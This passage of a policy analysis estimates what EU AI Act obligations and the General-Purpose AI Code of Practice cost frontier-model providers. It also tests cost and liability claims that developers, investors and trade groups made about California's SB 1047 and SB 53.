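| Documentation, including for companies that build on the model | All foundation models | Article 53, all general-purpose models | Yes |
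| Copyright | Summary of protected training data, for generative models | Article 53, a copyright policy and a summary of training content | No |
| Evaluation | All, with independent experts involved | Article 55, including adversarial testing | Yes |
| Reducing risks | All | Article 55 | No |
| Cybersecurity | All | Article 55, for the model and its physical infrastructure | No |
| Reporting serious incidents | Not listed | Article 55 | No |
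| Quality management system | All | Not listed | Yes |
| Checks on data sources and bias | All | No separate duty | No |

Article 28b was stricter overall than the final rules, mainly because it applied almost all of its duties to every model. Hacker called the final minimum standards toothless and criticized the deal for not involving outsiders in adversarial testing. But Article 28b didn't require providers to report incidents or have a general copyright policy. The Future Society also left several of the article's duties out of its estimate, so the estimate isn't necessarily an upper bound on the cost of the final rules.

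The biggest change is for models below 10^25 FLOP. Most of these no longer need the evaluations or the quality management system that Article 28b would have required. Of the €823,662 estimated for a 10^24 FLOP model (1.34% of the investment), only the €30,000 for documentation (0.05%) clearly remains, though the developer must also pay for the copyright policy and the training summary. The 1.34% figure from 2023 therefore does not describe a typical model of that size under the law as adopted.

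However, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It can base that decision on the model's capabilities or number of users, among other criteria, according to a European Commission question-and-answer page. It can also change the threshold. A small developer with a very capable model could then face the full set of duties without a frontier developer's budget.

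Leaving out the €330,000 for quality management would lower the estimate to about €651,000 for a 10^25 FLOP model and €1.1 million for a 10^26 FLOP model. These figures may be too low, because a developer still needs some internal procedures to manage risks and report incidents, whether or not these legally count as a quality management system.

The number of models has changed more than the duties have. The Future Society counted two models above 10^25 FLOP, one of them unconfirmed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an Epoch AI count of 30 by early 2025. At the original €981,281 per model, compliance for 30 models would cost about €29 million in total, or about €294 million if the cost per model were ten times as high. These costs would be small for the largest developers, but not necessarily for every company that has since crossed the threshold.

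### Later estimates

The Future Society described its estimate as a working document that it would keep updating. Three years later, it still appears to be the only published calculation made specifically for providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. Later research offers better material for a baseline. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in a draft of the Code with what leading companies already did or had promised to do. An analyst could use such a comparison to decide which work the law adds, whereas The Future Society had to rely mostly on its own judgment.

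Other authors have borrowed figures from the debate about high-risk systems. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might avoid the Act's requirements, cites a cost of up to €400,000 for "some AI systems and models". It treats this as equivalent to an overhead of up to 17% of development costs. Neither figure includes the evaluations that Article 55 requires.

The 17% and €400,000 figures give very different costs for a large model. At 17% of The Future Society's €1.99 billion investment figure, the cost would be about €339 million. That is almost 850 times the €400,000 and about 240 times The Future Society's own estimate for a model of that size.

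## Costing the Code of Practice measure by measure

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models and protect them against theft, but does not specify how much work that should take. The Code of Practice sets deadlines, lists safeguards and assigns responsibilities, so an analyst can estimate what each measure would cost one company and add up the costs.

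### What creates work

All three chapters of the Code apply to models with systemic risk. The table lists the main duties in the final text of July 2025, from the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, *Safety & Security Chapter* and copyright chapter.

| Duty | When the cost falls | Relief for smaller firms |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | Per model, plus updates | None specific |
| Copyright policy | Once, then yearly upkeep | Measures in proportion to size |
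| Safety and security framework | Once, then a review at least every 12 months | None specific |
| Model report | Per model, with an update at least every six months for the most capable models | Less detail |
| Evaluations | Per model, plus lighter tests during development | None specific |
| Outside evaluators | Per model, plus free access after release | The AI Office may help |
| Security measures | Once to set up, then every year | None based on size |
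| Incident reporting | Every year, plus extra work for each incident | None specific |
| Staff responsible for risk | Every year | One board member can replace a committee |

The documents are fairly cheap to produce. A provider can record the required facts about its model in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. It must keep old versions for 10 years and normally has 14 days to answer questions from companies that build on the model. It can base its framework, which describes how it assesses and limits risks, on the free text in *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

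The model report takes more work because the provider must use it to justify releasing the model. The provider must explain why the risks are acceptable, describe its safeguards and include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

The copyright policy can be a single document, but carrying it out takes engineering work. The provider's web crawlers must respect paywalls, obey the instructions that websites post for crawlers, and skip sites that European courts or authorities recognize as persistent infringers. The provider must also take steps to stop its model from reproducing protected training content, and handle complaints from rightsholders.

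Evaluations require specialists. Every provider has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also assess any other systemic risks it identifies. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. Testers have to get the model's best performance, for instance by fine-tuning it or giving it extra tools, because a weak test could miss a dangerous ability.

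The provider must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless it can't find a qualified one after a proper search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. This exception may matter a good deal, since Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes outside testers struggling with the workload. A shortage of evaluators could therefore raise the price of an evaluation, or remove the cost altogether if the provider can't find one.

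The security measures include encryption, background checks, limits on who can access the model's parameters, and a team that responds to break-ins. They must protect against insiders and outside attackers. The Code describes the outside attackers as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

Incident reporting costs money even in a year without incidents, because someone has to be ready to report one. A provider has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then has to update the authorities at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

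Finally, the Code calls for a board committee to oversee risk and an executive to monitor it. That executive can't also run research or product development, so a company whose head of research is also its head of safety may have to hire someone.

Small firms get little relief on the expensive items. They can shorten their model reports, but they still have to run the evaluations. The more valuable exemptions depend on the model rather than the firm's size. A provider can skip the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. It can also skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not create materially different ways for harm to happen.

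### Published figures

Neither the Commission nor the AI Office appears to have published a total cost for the Code or any of its drafts, and no signatory appears to have disclosed what it spends on compliance. The only reference to cost in the Code is a recital in which signatories recognize that assessing and reducing systemic risks merits "significant investment of time and resources".

Several published figures could pass for an estimate of the Code's cost, but each covers something else:

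- The Future Society estimated about €1 million per model at 10^25 FLOP, but for the European Parliament's Article 28b.
- *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the Code, cites an estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office of roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year. That is for a high-risk system. The article does not explain the method.
- Standard Intelligence puts first-year costs at €350,000 to €2.88 million. It added up staff, tools, infrastructure, outside advice and maintenance for three typical organizations, but again for high-risk systems.
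- CCIA's *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies* (2025), from a technology trade association, gives $2.2 billion a year in compliance costs for US companies. That covers EU digital rules as a whole.

Public contracts are more useful because they show what buyers pay for similar work. The AI Office issued a €9.08 million tender for help assessing the risks of general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The tender has six lots, averaging about €1.51 million each, and four of them match the four risks that every provider must assess. One winner, FAR.AI, will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The AI Office is paying for enforcement, but a provider needs much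 the same expertise.

The UK has bought a smaller piece of related work, an outside review of the methods that the government's AI Security Institute uses. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies* lists offers of about £64,000 for the work.

### An illustrative estimate for one provider

The estimate below is illustrative. The wages and most of the outside fees come from published figures, but the staff numbers are assumptions. The low column is for a provider that does the minimum a regulator might plausibly accept, and the high column is for one that reads the Code strictly and staffs every task generously.

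The provider releases three models a year, each more capable than the last, so it can't use either exemption. Staff numbers are in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person working full time for a year. The wages come from The Future Society and are €200,000 a year for office staff, such as lawyers and operations managers, and €425,000 for technical staff.

| Item | Low: FTE and fees | Low cost (€ thousand) | High: FTE and fees | High cost (€ thousand) | Share added by the Code |
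|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | 0.3 office | 60 | 1.5 office | 300 | 50% |
| Copyright policy | 0.5 office | 100 | 2 office, 1 technical | 825 | 100% |
| Framework | 0.5 office | 100 | 1 office, 1 technical | 625 | 20% |
| Model reports | 0.6 office, 0.6 technical | 375 | 2 office, 2 technical | 1,250 | 50% |
| The provider's own evaluations | 2.2 technical | 935 | 20 technical | 8,500 | 20% |
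| Outside evaluators | 0.5 technical, €0.69 million in fees | 904 | 3 technical, €6.05 million in fees | 7,328 | 50% |
| Security | 10 technical, €1 million in fees | 5,250 | 50 technical, €3 million in fees | 24,250 | 20% |
| Monitoring and incident reports | 1 office, 1 technical | 625 | 5 office, 5 technical | 3,125 | 50% |
| Staff responsible for risk | 2 office | 400 | 6 office | 1,200 | 50% |
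| **Total** | 19.2 FTE, €1.69 million in fees | **8,749** | 99.5 FTE, €9.05 million in fees | **47,403** | |
| **Incremental cost** | | **2,539** | | **14,102** | |

The compliance cost is therefore about €8.7 million to €47.4 million a year.

#### How the largest items were built

For the provider's own evaluations, the low figure assumes that two people test each of the four risks for 20 business days per model:

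2 people × 4 risks × 20 days × 3 models = 480 working days

At 220 working days a year, that is about 2.2 FTE. The high figure is based on five people working on each risk all year, which allows for building new tests and testing models during development.

The low figure for outside evaluators uses The Future Society's price of €57,600 per evaluation, which covers ten days of expert work and a flat fee. Evaluating each of the three models once for each of the four risks takes 12 evaluations and costs €691,200. The high figure uses €1.51 million per risk, the average value of a lot in the AI Office's tender. That is a high estimate for one provider, because the AI Office can use the work it buys to assess many companies' models.

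The low estimate of €57,600 for an evaluation may well be too low for cyber risks. One tester told Axios that a proper test would mean buying unpublished software vulnerabilities, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, so a single one could cost more than the estimate for the whole evaluation.

Security is the least certain item. There appears to be no published total cost for the Code's measures, so the figure has to be built from wages. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, since a week has 168 hours and people take holidays. The low estimate adds five more employees to maintain encryption, access controls and the other safeguards. The high estimate of 50 employees is a guess at how many a large developer with several data centers might need.

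The security fees pay for outside experts to attack the company's systems and report what they find. The price of €1 million per exercise is the maximum budget of the attackers described in the Code, on the assumption that a simulated attack costs about as much as a real one. The low estimate includes one exercise a year and the high estimate one per model.

#### What drives the range

Security accounts for 49% of the gap between the low and high totals, so better evidence on security spending would improve the estimate most. The provider's own evaluations account for 20% of the gap and outside evaluators for 17%. The paperwork (documentation, the copyright policy, the framework and the model reports) makes up only 6% to 7% of either total.

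The total also depends on wages, and the €425,000 figure is a top US salary. If every wage were half as high, as it might be at a European developer, the total would be about €5.2 million to €28.2 million.

The number of releases has little effect on the total. With one release a year instead of three, the low total would fall only to about €7.2 million, because the company would still need its security team and risk staff. The cost per model would rise from €2.9 million to €7.2 million, so a per-model figure for the Code means little unless the number of models is also given.

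#### What companies already do

The last column of the table excludes the baseline. For most of the safety measures in the Code's third draft, Stelling and colleagues found relevant passages in the public documents of at least five companies. ALLAI, a Dutch organization that took part in the drafting, likewise describes the framework and model reports in its *GPAI Code of Practice* as formal versions of what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had.

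Outside testing also happens without a regulator's order. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations that the organization carried out with developers, including one of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

This evidence supports a large discount but does not determine its size. A company can describe a practice in a policy document and spend very little on it, and Stelling and colleagues did not assess whether any company complied. The percentages in the table are therefore assumptions:

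- The Code adds only 20% to spending on the framework, the provider's own evaluations and security, since leading developers have their own reasons to do most of this work.
- It adds 50% for documentation, model reports, outside evaluators, incident reporting and risk staff. Companies do some of this already, but the Code sets deadlines and formats. Prović notes that it is more prescriptive than earlier voluntary commitments.
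- It adds the full cost of the copyright policy, because those measures reflect specific EU law.

On these assumptions, the incremental cost is €2.5 million to €14.1 million a year, or about 30% of the full cost. If the developer would have paid for all the security work anyway, the range falls to €1.5 million to €9.3 million. A new company with no framework and no safety team would pay much closer to the full cost.

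#### What the estimate omits

Like The Future Society's estimate, the table leaves out delay and the cost of making a model safer after a bad test result. A filter on what users send the model, for example, costs more to run as the number of users grows. The Code forbids signatories from releasing a model until they have judged its risks acceptable, so a failed test could hold up a product for months.

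Computing power for the tests is also missing, and its cost is hard to predict. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, explains that models do better on many tasks when they run for longer, which makes it more expensive to find the limit of what they can do. The price of any given level of performance, however, falls between nine-fold and 900-fold a year. A test that was expensive last year may therefore be cheap now, but the newest model needs a harder one.

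Costs could also exceed the high column. A blogger's guess, reproduced in the Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Apollo Research*, is that METR spends $5 million a year and Apollo Research, another nonprofit evaluator, $15 million. The blogger allows $25 million for OpenAI to do the same work itself, because companies pay higher salaries. At the exchange rate used for the other figures, that is about €23 million, compared with €15.8 million for both kinds of evaluation in the high column. The guess has no detailed calculation behind it, but it is a reason to be careful about relying on a few public prices.

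#### The same cost at a smaller company

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model at the 10^25 FLOP threshold at tens of millions of euros. Suppose a company trains three such models a year for €30 million each. The low total of €8.7 million would be almost 10% of its €90 million training bill, but less than 1% for a developer that spends €1 billion a year on training.

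The smaller company is exempt from the security commitment if anyone can download a more capable model than its own. Its low total would then fall to €3.5 million, or about 4% of its training bill, though its high total would still be about €23 million, or 26%. Since strong models are available for download, many companies just above the threshold could probably claim this exemption. For them, an estimate that includes the cost of a frontier developer's security would be far too high.

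### The dispute over the burden

The European Commission argues that signing the Code makes compliance cheaper. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance another way will have. The Commission also plans to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. ALLAI expects signatories to face fewer audits, and other companies to need gap analyses, independent evaluations and extensive documentation.

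None of this comes with a figure, but it is easy to estimate the cost of a gap analysis, which compares what a company does with what the law requires. If two office staff and two technical staff spent three months on one, it would cost €312,500 at the wages above. A company that signs would save that amount, which is less than 4% of the low total. Avoiding a long investigation would be worth more.

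The Commission's page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta is not on the list.

In July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, defended the company's refusal to sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. One reply, in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), is that the Code is voluntary and not meant to impose new obligations. That only partly answers Meta, because if companies that refuse to sign can expect closer scrutiny, they have a strong reason to follow the Code's measures anyway.

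Refusing to sign the Code doesn't remove most of Meta's compliance cost, because Meta still has the duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. At most, it could save the cost of the items that the Code covers in much more detail than the Act: the framework, the model reports, the outside evaluators and the risk staff. Those make up €1.8 million of the low total and €10.4 million of the high one, roughly a fifth of each. The true saving would be smaller, since the Act also requires providers to assess and reduce risks, which takes some staff and records.

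Some of the industry's more specific objections can be priced the same way. Project DisCo, an industry blog, complained that a draft of the Code required outside assessments, which it said lawmakers had rejected while negotiating the Act. The objection has some basis, because a recital in the Act allows either internal or independent external testing. The final Code kept the requirement but added exceptions. In the table, outside evaluators cost €0.9 million to €7.3 million, and about half of that is incremental.

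Developers accept some outside testing but dispute who should decide when a test is worth paying for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers outside testing valuable "in appropriate contexts", depending for instance on how close a model is to a dangerous level of capability and how much expertise the company has.

*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to the second draft partly because writing reports every six months would keep essential staff from their main work. The low estimate puts one model report at €125,000, so an update that took half as much work would cost €62,500. The final text also waives the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities and behavior have not changed, or if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month. Companies that can hire more staff can therefore deal with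 this objection at little cost. For a small team whose only specialist has to stop other work to write the report, the cost is higher than that person's wages.

The same paper warns that disclosure could expose trade secrets, which would be an indirect cost. The AI Office has to keep what it receives confidential, which lowers the risk, but estimating the cost would still require knowing how likely a leak is and what a competitor could do with the information.

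Legal certainty is the hardest to price, and the two sides disagree even on whether signing increases or reduces it. The risk of a fine also affects which route is cheaper. The maximum fine for a company with €10 billion in turnover is €300 million. If signing lowered the yearly chance of that fine by one percentage point, it would save an expected €3 million a year, more than the low estimate of the cost the Code adds. Signing would have an expected cost of the same amount if it raised the chance by one point, as Meta might fear.

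## Testing the claims of developers and trade groups

An analyst can estimate the costs behind most objections to the Code of Practice, including Meta's, because the Code spells out what a company has to do. Claims by companies, investors and trade groups about California's SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025 are harder to test, because hardly any included a compliance cost figure. Supporters of the bills rarely gave one either.

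Most of the claims are about the cost of carrying out the duties, legal risk, delay, or the loss of companies and investment, and each kind of claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What opponents and developers offered in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The duties are expensive | Staff hours, auditors' quotes, or the cost of similar work | One developer's experience of two product launches, without hours or costs |
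| Liability will deter developers and investors | Insurance quotes, changed investment terms, or deals that fell through | Readings of the bill's text |
| Products will come out late or not at all | Release dates, revenue, and the legal requirement that caused the wait | Two companies that withheld products in Europe |
| Companies or investment will leave | Moves or cancelled investments with a clear link to a similar law | The size of the industry, and companies that moved before the bill existed |

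### Direct burden

Anthropic already followed a safety policy much like the one SB 1047 would have required, and had used its policy for two product launches. In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) called the policy "a reasonable burden" for a company that could afford to train a model costing more than $100 million. It gave no figures for hours or costs, but said its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting and refining the policy.

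That drafting was probably affordable. Having five senior people each spend a quarter of their time on it for six months would cost about €266,000, at the €425,000 salary that The Future Society used. Testing and security would cost far more, according to the estimates for the Code.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest, because a law that requires what one company already does costs that company less than it costs competitors who have to start from nothing.

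Even so, Anthropic refused to support the July version of the bill. Its main objection was that the state could punish a company for an inadequate safety plan before any harm had happened. It also wanted 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, because the shorter deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident.

Legislators then adopted many of Anthropic's amendments. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill probably presented "a feasible compliance burden" and that its benefits likely outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. It still worried about the audits, since auditors would have to judge whether a company had met vague standards such as "reasonable care". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024), which opposed the bill, also expected audits to be difficult for auditors and companies because there were no standard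 tests for AI safety. Neither company estimated what an audit would cost.

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote that bill and SB 53. The company argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that the bill would drive engineers out of California, but it gave no figures. It also wrote that voluntary federal commitments had reinforced its "existing practices", which suggests that it would have done some of the required testing without the bill.

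Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is close to the truth, although OpenAI did object to state agencies overseeing risks such as chemical and nuclear weapons. It did not identify a duty that would be expensive to carry out.

Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern. Meta warned that the bill could make California unfavorable to AI development and deployment, as ThePrint reported.

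The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) argued that complying with SB 1047 would be hardest for startups with small teams. Fixed costs, such as those of the quality management systems that the AI Act requires, do burden small companies more. But the argument holds only if SB 1047 would have applied to small companies.

### Did the bill cover startups?

The July 2024 version covered a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. a16z, which had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, said even early-stage startups had training costs that "routinely exceed" $100 million. As evidence, it said many startups had raised well over that amount. But the money a company raises also pays for staff, offices and finding customers, and may have to cover several models.

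NVCA's figures point the other way. It counted more than 4,200 AI startups in California that had raised $159 billion since 2020:

$159 billion ÷ 4,200 = about $38 million each

So the average startup could not have paid for one covered model even by spending all the money it raised on computing power. A few very large companies probably pull up the average, in which case the typical startup raised even less.

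To show that the bill would soon cover many models, a16z cited three that had passed 3 × 10^25 operations. They came from Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of which is a small startup. That threshold also applied only to fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and only if the original model was itself covered. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations at that point.

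a16z was right that more models would reach the computing threshold. At the growth rate it cited, 4.1-fold a year, the computing power used for the largest models would rise from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about ten months. But a model also had to cost more than $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) noted that regulators could change the computing threshold from 2027 but not the cost threshold. If computing power became half as expensive, a developer could use twice as much before the bill applied.

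a16z pointed out that the cost threshold did not yet apply to fine-tuning. But at $100 million for 10^26 operations, fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $30 million, which few startups could afford. a16z also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, but the committee's definition of a developer includes only those who train a covered model or fine-tune one above the compute threshold.

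Y Combinator, an investor in early-stage startups, organized a letter that more than 140 technology companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The signatures show that many founders were worried, but not how many of them planned to spend $100 million on training a model.

Supporters also made weak claims about startups. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) wrote in May that the vast majority of AI startups would avoid the bill's requirements. He based this partly on the high cost of training a covered model, but the bill did not yet have a cost threshold. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model with similar capabilities. A startup that later matched such a model with much less computing power could have had duties under the bill.

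In the same letter, Wiener acknowledged that the wording might burden smaller developers. He was considering changes to assure startups and academics not training frontier models from scratch that they faced "no new requirements". By July, legislators had added the $100 million threshold, which made that promise much more realistic.

In a letter to Y Combinator and a16z on 1 July, Wiener (2024) wrote that startups "aren't covered by the bill". This overstated the exemption, which applied to cheap models rather than to startups. A startup that spent $150 million on computing power to train a model with 10^26 operations would have had the same duties as Google.

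A startup with no duties under a law could still face indirect costs. If a developer with $1 billion in revenue spent $10 million on compliance and passed all of it on to customers, its prices would rise by 1%. A startup that paid $500,000 a year to use the developer's models would then pay $5,000 more a year. Losing access to a model would do the startup far more damage, and a16z warned that this could happen if a court ordered the model shut down.

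### Legal risk

Investors had a better argument in the risk of liability than in the cost of paperwork. A company can budget for a report or an audit more easily than for a lawsuit over a catastrophe that a stranger causes with its model.

Suppose a developer expects to make $30 million from a new model, before subtracting $1 million in compliance costs and any liability for harm. It thinks there is a 1% chance that someone will use the model to cause $2 billion in damage. If the developer would have to pay for all of that damage, its expected liability is $20 million, which still leaves an expected profit of $9 million.

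But nobody knows whether 1% is right. The expected liability is only $2 million at 0.1%, but at 5% it is $100 million and the model isn't worth releasing. The compliance work costs $1 million in every case. An investor who can't tell which estimate is right may well put the money into something else.

Some of this risk exists without a new law. Wiener pointed out that people can already sue a developer whose model harms them. Suppose existing law would make the developer pay half of the $2 billion on average, and the bill would raise this to 80%. With a 1% chance of the catastrophe, expected liability would rise from $10 million to $16 million, so the bill would add only $6 million.

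How much liability SB 1047 would have added was in dispute. Wiener called the liability it created "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law", arguing that only the Attorney General could sue, and only if a developer had neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. He was wrong about the last condition, because the Attorney General could also go to court over an imminent threat to public safety, as Wiener had explained in May.

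The comparison with existing law was also misleading. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) described the bill's duties as cumulative with those under other laws, so any liability it created would add to existing liability. According to a16z, existing liability is limited because software companies usually limit by contract what their users can claim. The bill would have added penalties and possible shutdown orders.

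One provision in the March 2024 version could have worried investors in particular. They can normally lose no more than the money they put into a company, but the provision would have let courts look past a company's formal structure in some cases, for example if it had set up affiliates to limit its liability unreasonably.

The Assembly committee's staff called the bill's requirements "not onerous" but questioned whether developers could meet one of them. A developer would have been responsible for the safety of its model even after someone else fine-tuned it using up to almost a third of the computing power used for the original training. Staff wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible." They cited a leaked estimate that GPT-4's training used 13 trillion tokens, which are small pieces of text. OpenAI had indicated that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens could start to change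 a model's behavior.

This is good evidence for the investors' argument, because a company can spend little on trying to meet a duty and still be unsure whether it has complied. The problem remained in the final text, which kept the computing threshold for fine-tuning and added a $10 million cost threshold. Responsibility passed to whoever fine-tuned the model only if the work exceeded both.

The claims about prison were weaker. Wiener's July letter quotes Y Combinator's warning that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill's criminal penalty was for perjury, which requires a knowingly false statement. a16z accepted that perjury has to be willful, but expected startups to hire expensive lawyers to avoid any risk. At the €250 to €1,600 an hour that companies reported to Renda and colleagues, 100 hours of advice would cost €25,000 to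 €160,000. That would matter to a small company but is small compared with a $100 million training run.

Some warnings were about wording that legislators had already removed. On 6 August, NVCA objected to a test requiring developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. Three days later CalChamber, the California Chamber of Commerce, criticized a duty to make a "positive safety determination" before training. By then the bill instead required a safety protocol that gave reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk.

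Anthropic considered the liability a benefit because linking it to the quality of a company's safety plan would give the company a reason to write a plan that worked. Damages also aren't a net cost to society the way compliance work is. A developer that pays victims $2 billion takes over a loss that they would otherwise have borne. The cost to society comes from lawyers' time and from useful investments that investors abandon.

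In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, Ari Kagan, an AI consultant working with Wiener, tried to reassure companies by calling enforcement "extremely light-touch" because the Attorney General had limited capacity. Limited capacity would not reduce the compliance work of a company that obeys the law. It would also do little to reassure an investor worried about a catastrophe, since the Attorney General would be most likely to pursue that kind of case.

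Better evidence could have come from an insurer quoting a price to cover the liability, or an investor showing that it had changed the terms of a deal. Newsom's veto in September 2024 offered another test. If the bill seriously threatened developers, the most exposed companies should have gained value after the veto. However, the effect might be too small to see for a company as large as Google, and investors may have expected the veto.

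### Delay

The cost of delay is easier to estimate than the cost of liability, because an analyst can start from a company's revenue. SB 53's full duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company just above that threshold brings in about $41.7 million a month.

Customers would keep paying for a developer's existing models during a one-month delay to a new one, so the delay would not cost the developer $41.7 million. If the new model would bring in an extra $100 million over 12 months, that is about $8.3 million a month, but the cost of the delay depends on what happens afterward.

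| After a one-month delay | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| The model still sells for 12 months, starting a month later | $0.8 million |
| The next model arrives on its original date, so this one sells for 11 months | $8.3 million |
| The model sells for 11 months, and a tenth of its customers have gone to a competitor for good | $17.5 million |

In the first case, the company receives all of the $100 million a month late, which costs it about $833,000 at a 10% annual cost of capital. In the second, it loses one month's extra revenue, about $8.3 million. In the third, it loses that month's revenue and a tenth of the remaining $91.7 million.

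These figures still overstate lost profit, because a company doesn't pay for computing power to serve customers it doesn't have. If running the model costs half of what customers pay, all three figures fall by half. But a company in a close race with a competitor could lose more than a tenth of its customers.

The cost of a delay counts as a compliance cost only if the law caused the delay. SB 53 has no approval process or waiting period. A developer can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model, so a company that writes the report during testing may lose no time. SB 1047 could have caused longer delays. Starting in 2028, the June 2024 version required a certificate from an auditor before a model's release, but the final text required an annual audit instead.

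a16z cited Apple and Meta as evidence that regulation can keep products off the market, because both had announced that they would withhold some AI products in the EU. A letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), also cited Meta's decision. These announcements are better evidence than predictions because they report decisions the companies had made. But Apple's announcement was about an EU competition law for large technology platforms, which has little in common with SB 1047. And a company that withholds a product in one region loses only that region's sales.

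Companies also delay models for their own reasons. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. If OpenAI would have applied those requirements without any law, estimates should not attribute the cost of the delays to the law.

SB 53 makes that harder to judge, because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A company that breaches its own framework by releasing a model risks a penalty of up to $1 million. In the example above, one month's extra revenue is more than eight times the maximum penalty, so the penalty alone would not explain a long delay. The company's own standards, its reputation, fear of lawsuits or its commitments under the EU's Code of Practice are more likely causes.

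### The Encina study

The most detailed claim about companies leaving came from the consultancy Encina Advisors in *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills*, a study for CalChamber dated 12 August 2024. The study concludes that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries will close or leave the state because of SB 1047, but concedes that the loss is difficult to quantify because the industry is so new.

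The study's many figures measure the industry rather than the effect of the bill. AI startups in the San Francisco Bay Area raised $27.4 billion in 2023, 52.6% of the global total. A Forbes list of the 50 most promising private AI companies included 32 from California. Encina did not estimate how many companies the bill would cover, how likely each was to leave or how many jobs would leave with it.

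Several of the figures also cover more than AI. The study counts 111,259 jobs in what it calls "one AI-related industry". This is a statistical class for research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, excluding nanotechnology and biotechnology. According to Encina, it includes OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would also include a laboratory that develops new batteries. Anthropic, one of the few companies likely to train a covered model, put its California workforce in the hundreds, which is less than 1% of the jobs counted.

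Encina's study prints two conflicting job figures without comment. One source puts 59% of US AI job postings in the Bay Area, while another puts 15.31% in all of California. The Bay Area can't have a larger share than the state it is in, so the two sources must count different things.

There is also an arithmetic error. Encina wrote that California's revenue from capital gains taxes rose from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years, "a 32% increase". The correct calculation is:

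($17.6 billion − $7.6 billion) ÷ $7.6 billion = 132%

The mistake understates the growth, so it does not help Encina's argument, but it suggests that nobody checked the figure carefully. Encina acknowledged that AI companies accounted for only part of the revenue.

For the effect on startups, Encina relied on a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, an interview with one of the firm's partners. Midha asked whether expenses such as salaries, data or earlier training runs counted toward the $100 million threshold. The Assembly committee's June definition had largely answered this by counting the cost of computing power at average market prices. Citing an opponent of the bill is a fair way to show what investors feared, but it is not independent evidence that the fear was justified.

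The study does contain enough data for a rough estimate. Encina calculated that the 111,259 workers paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax, or $16,700 each. Suppose five covered developers each employ 2,000 people in California, and each has a 10% chance of moving half its jobs away:

5 × 2,000 × 50% × 10% = 500 jobs

500 × $16,700 = about $8.4 million a year in lost income tax

If the large developers had a 50% chance of leaving, the figures would be 2,500 jobs and $42 million a year. These inputs are assumptions, and the estimate leaves out corporate taxes, capital gains and startups that might follow the large developers. But the estimate shows what Encina would have needed to find out. The Legislative Analyst's Office likewise treated the revenue effects of a later AI ballot measure as uncertain.

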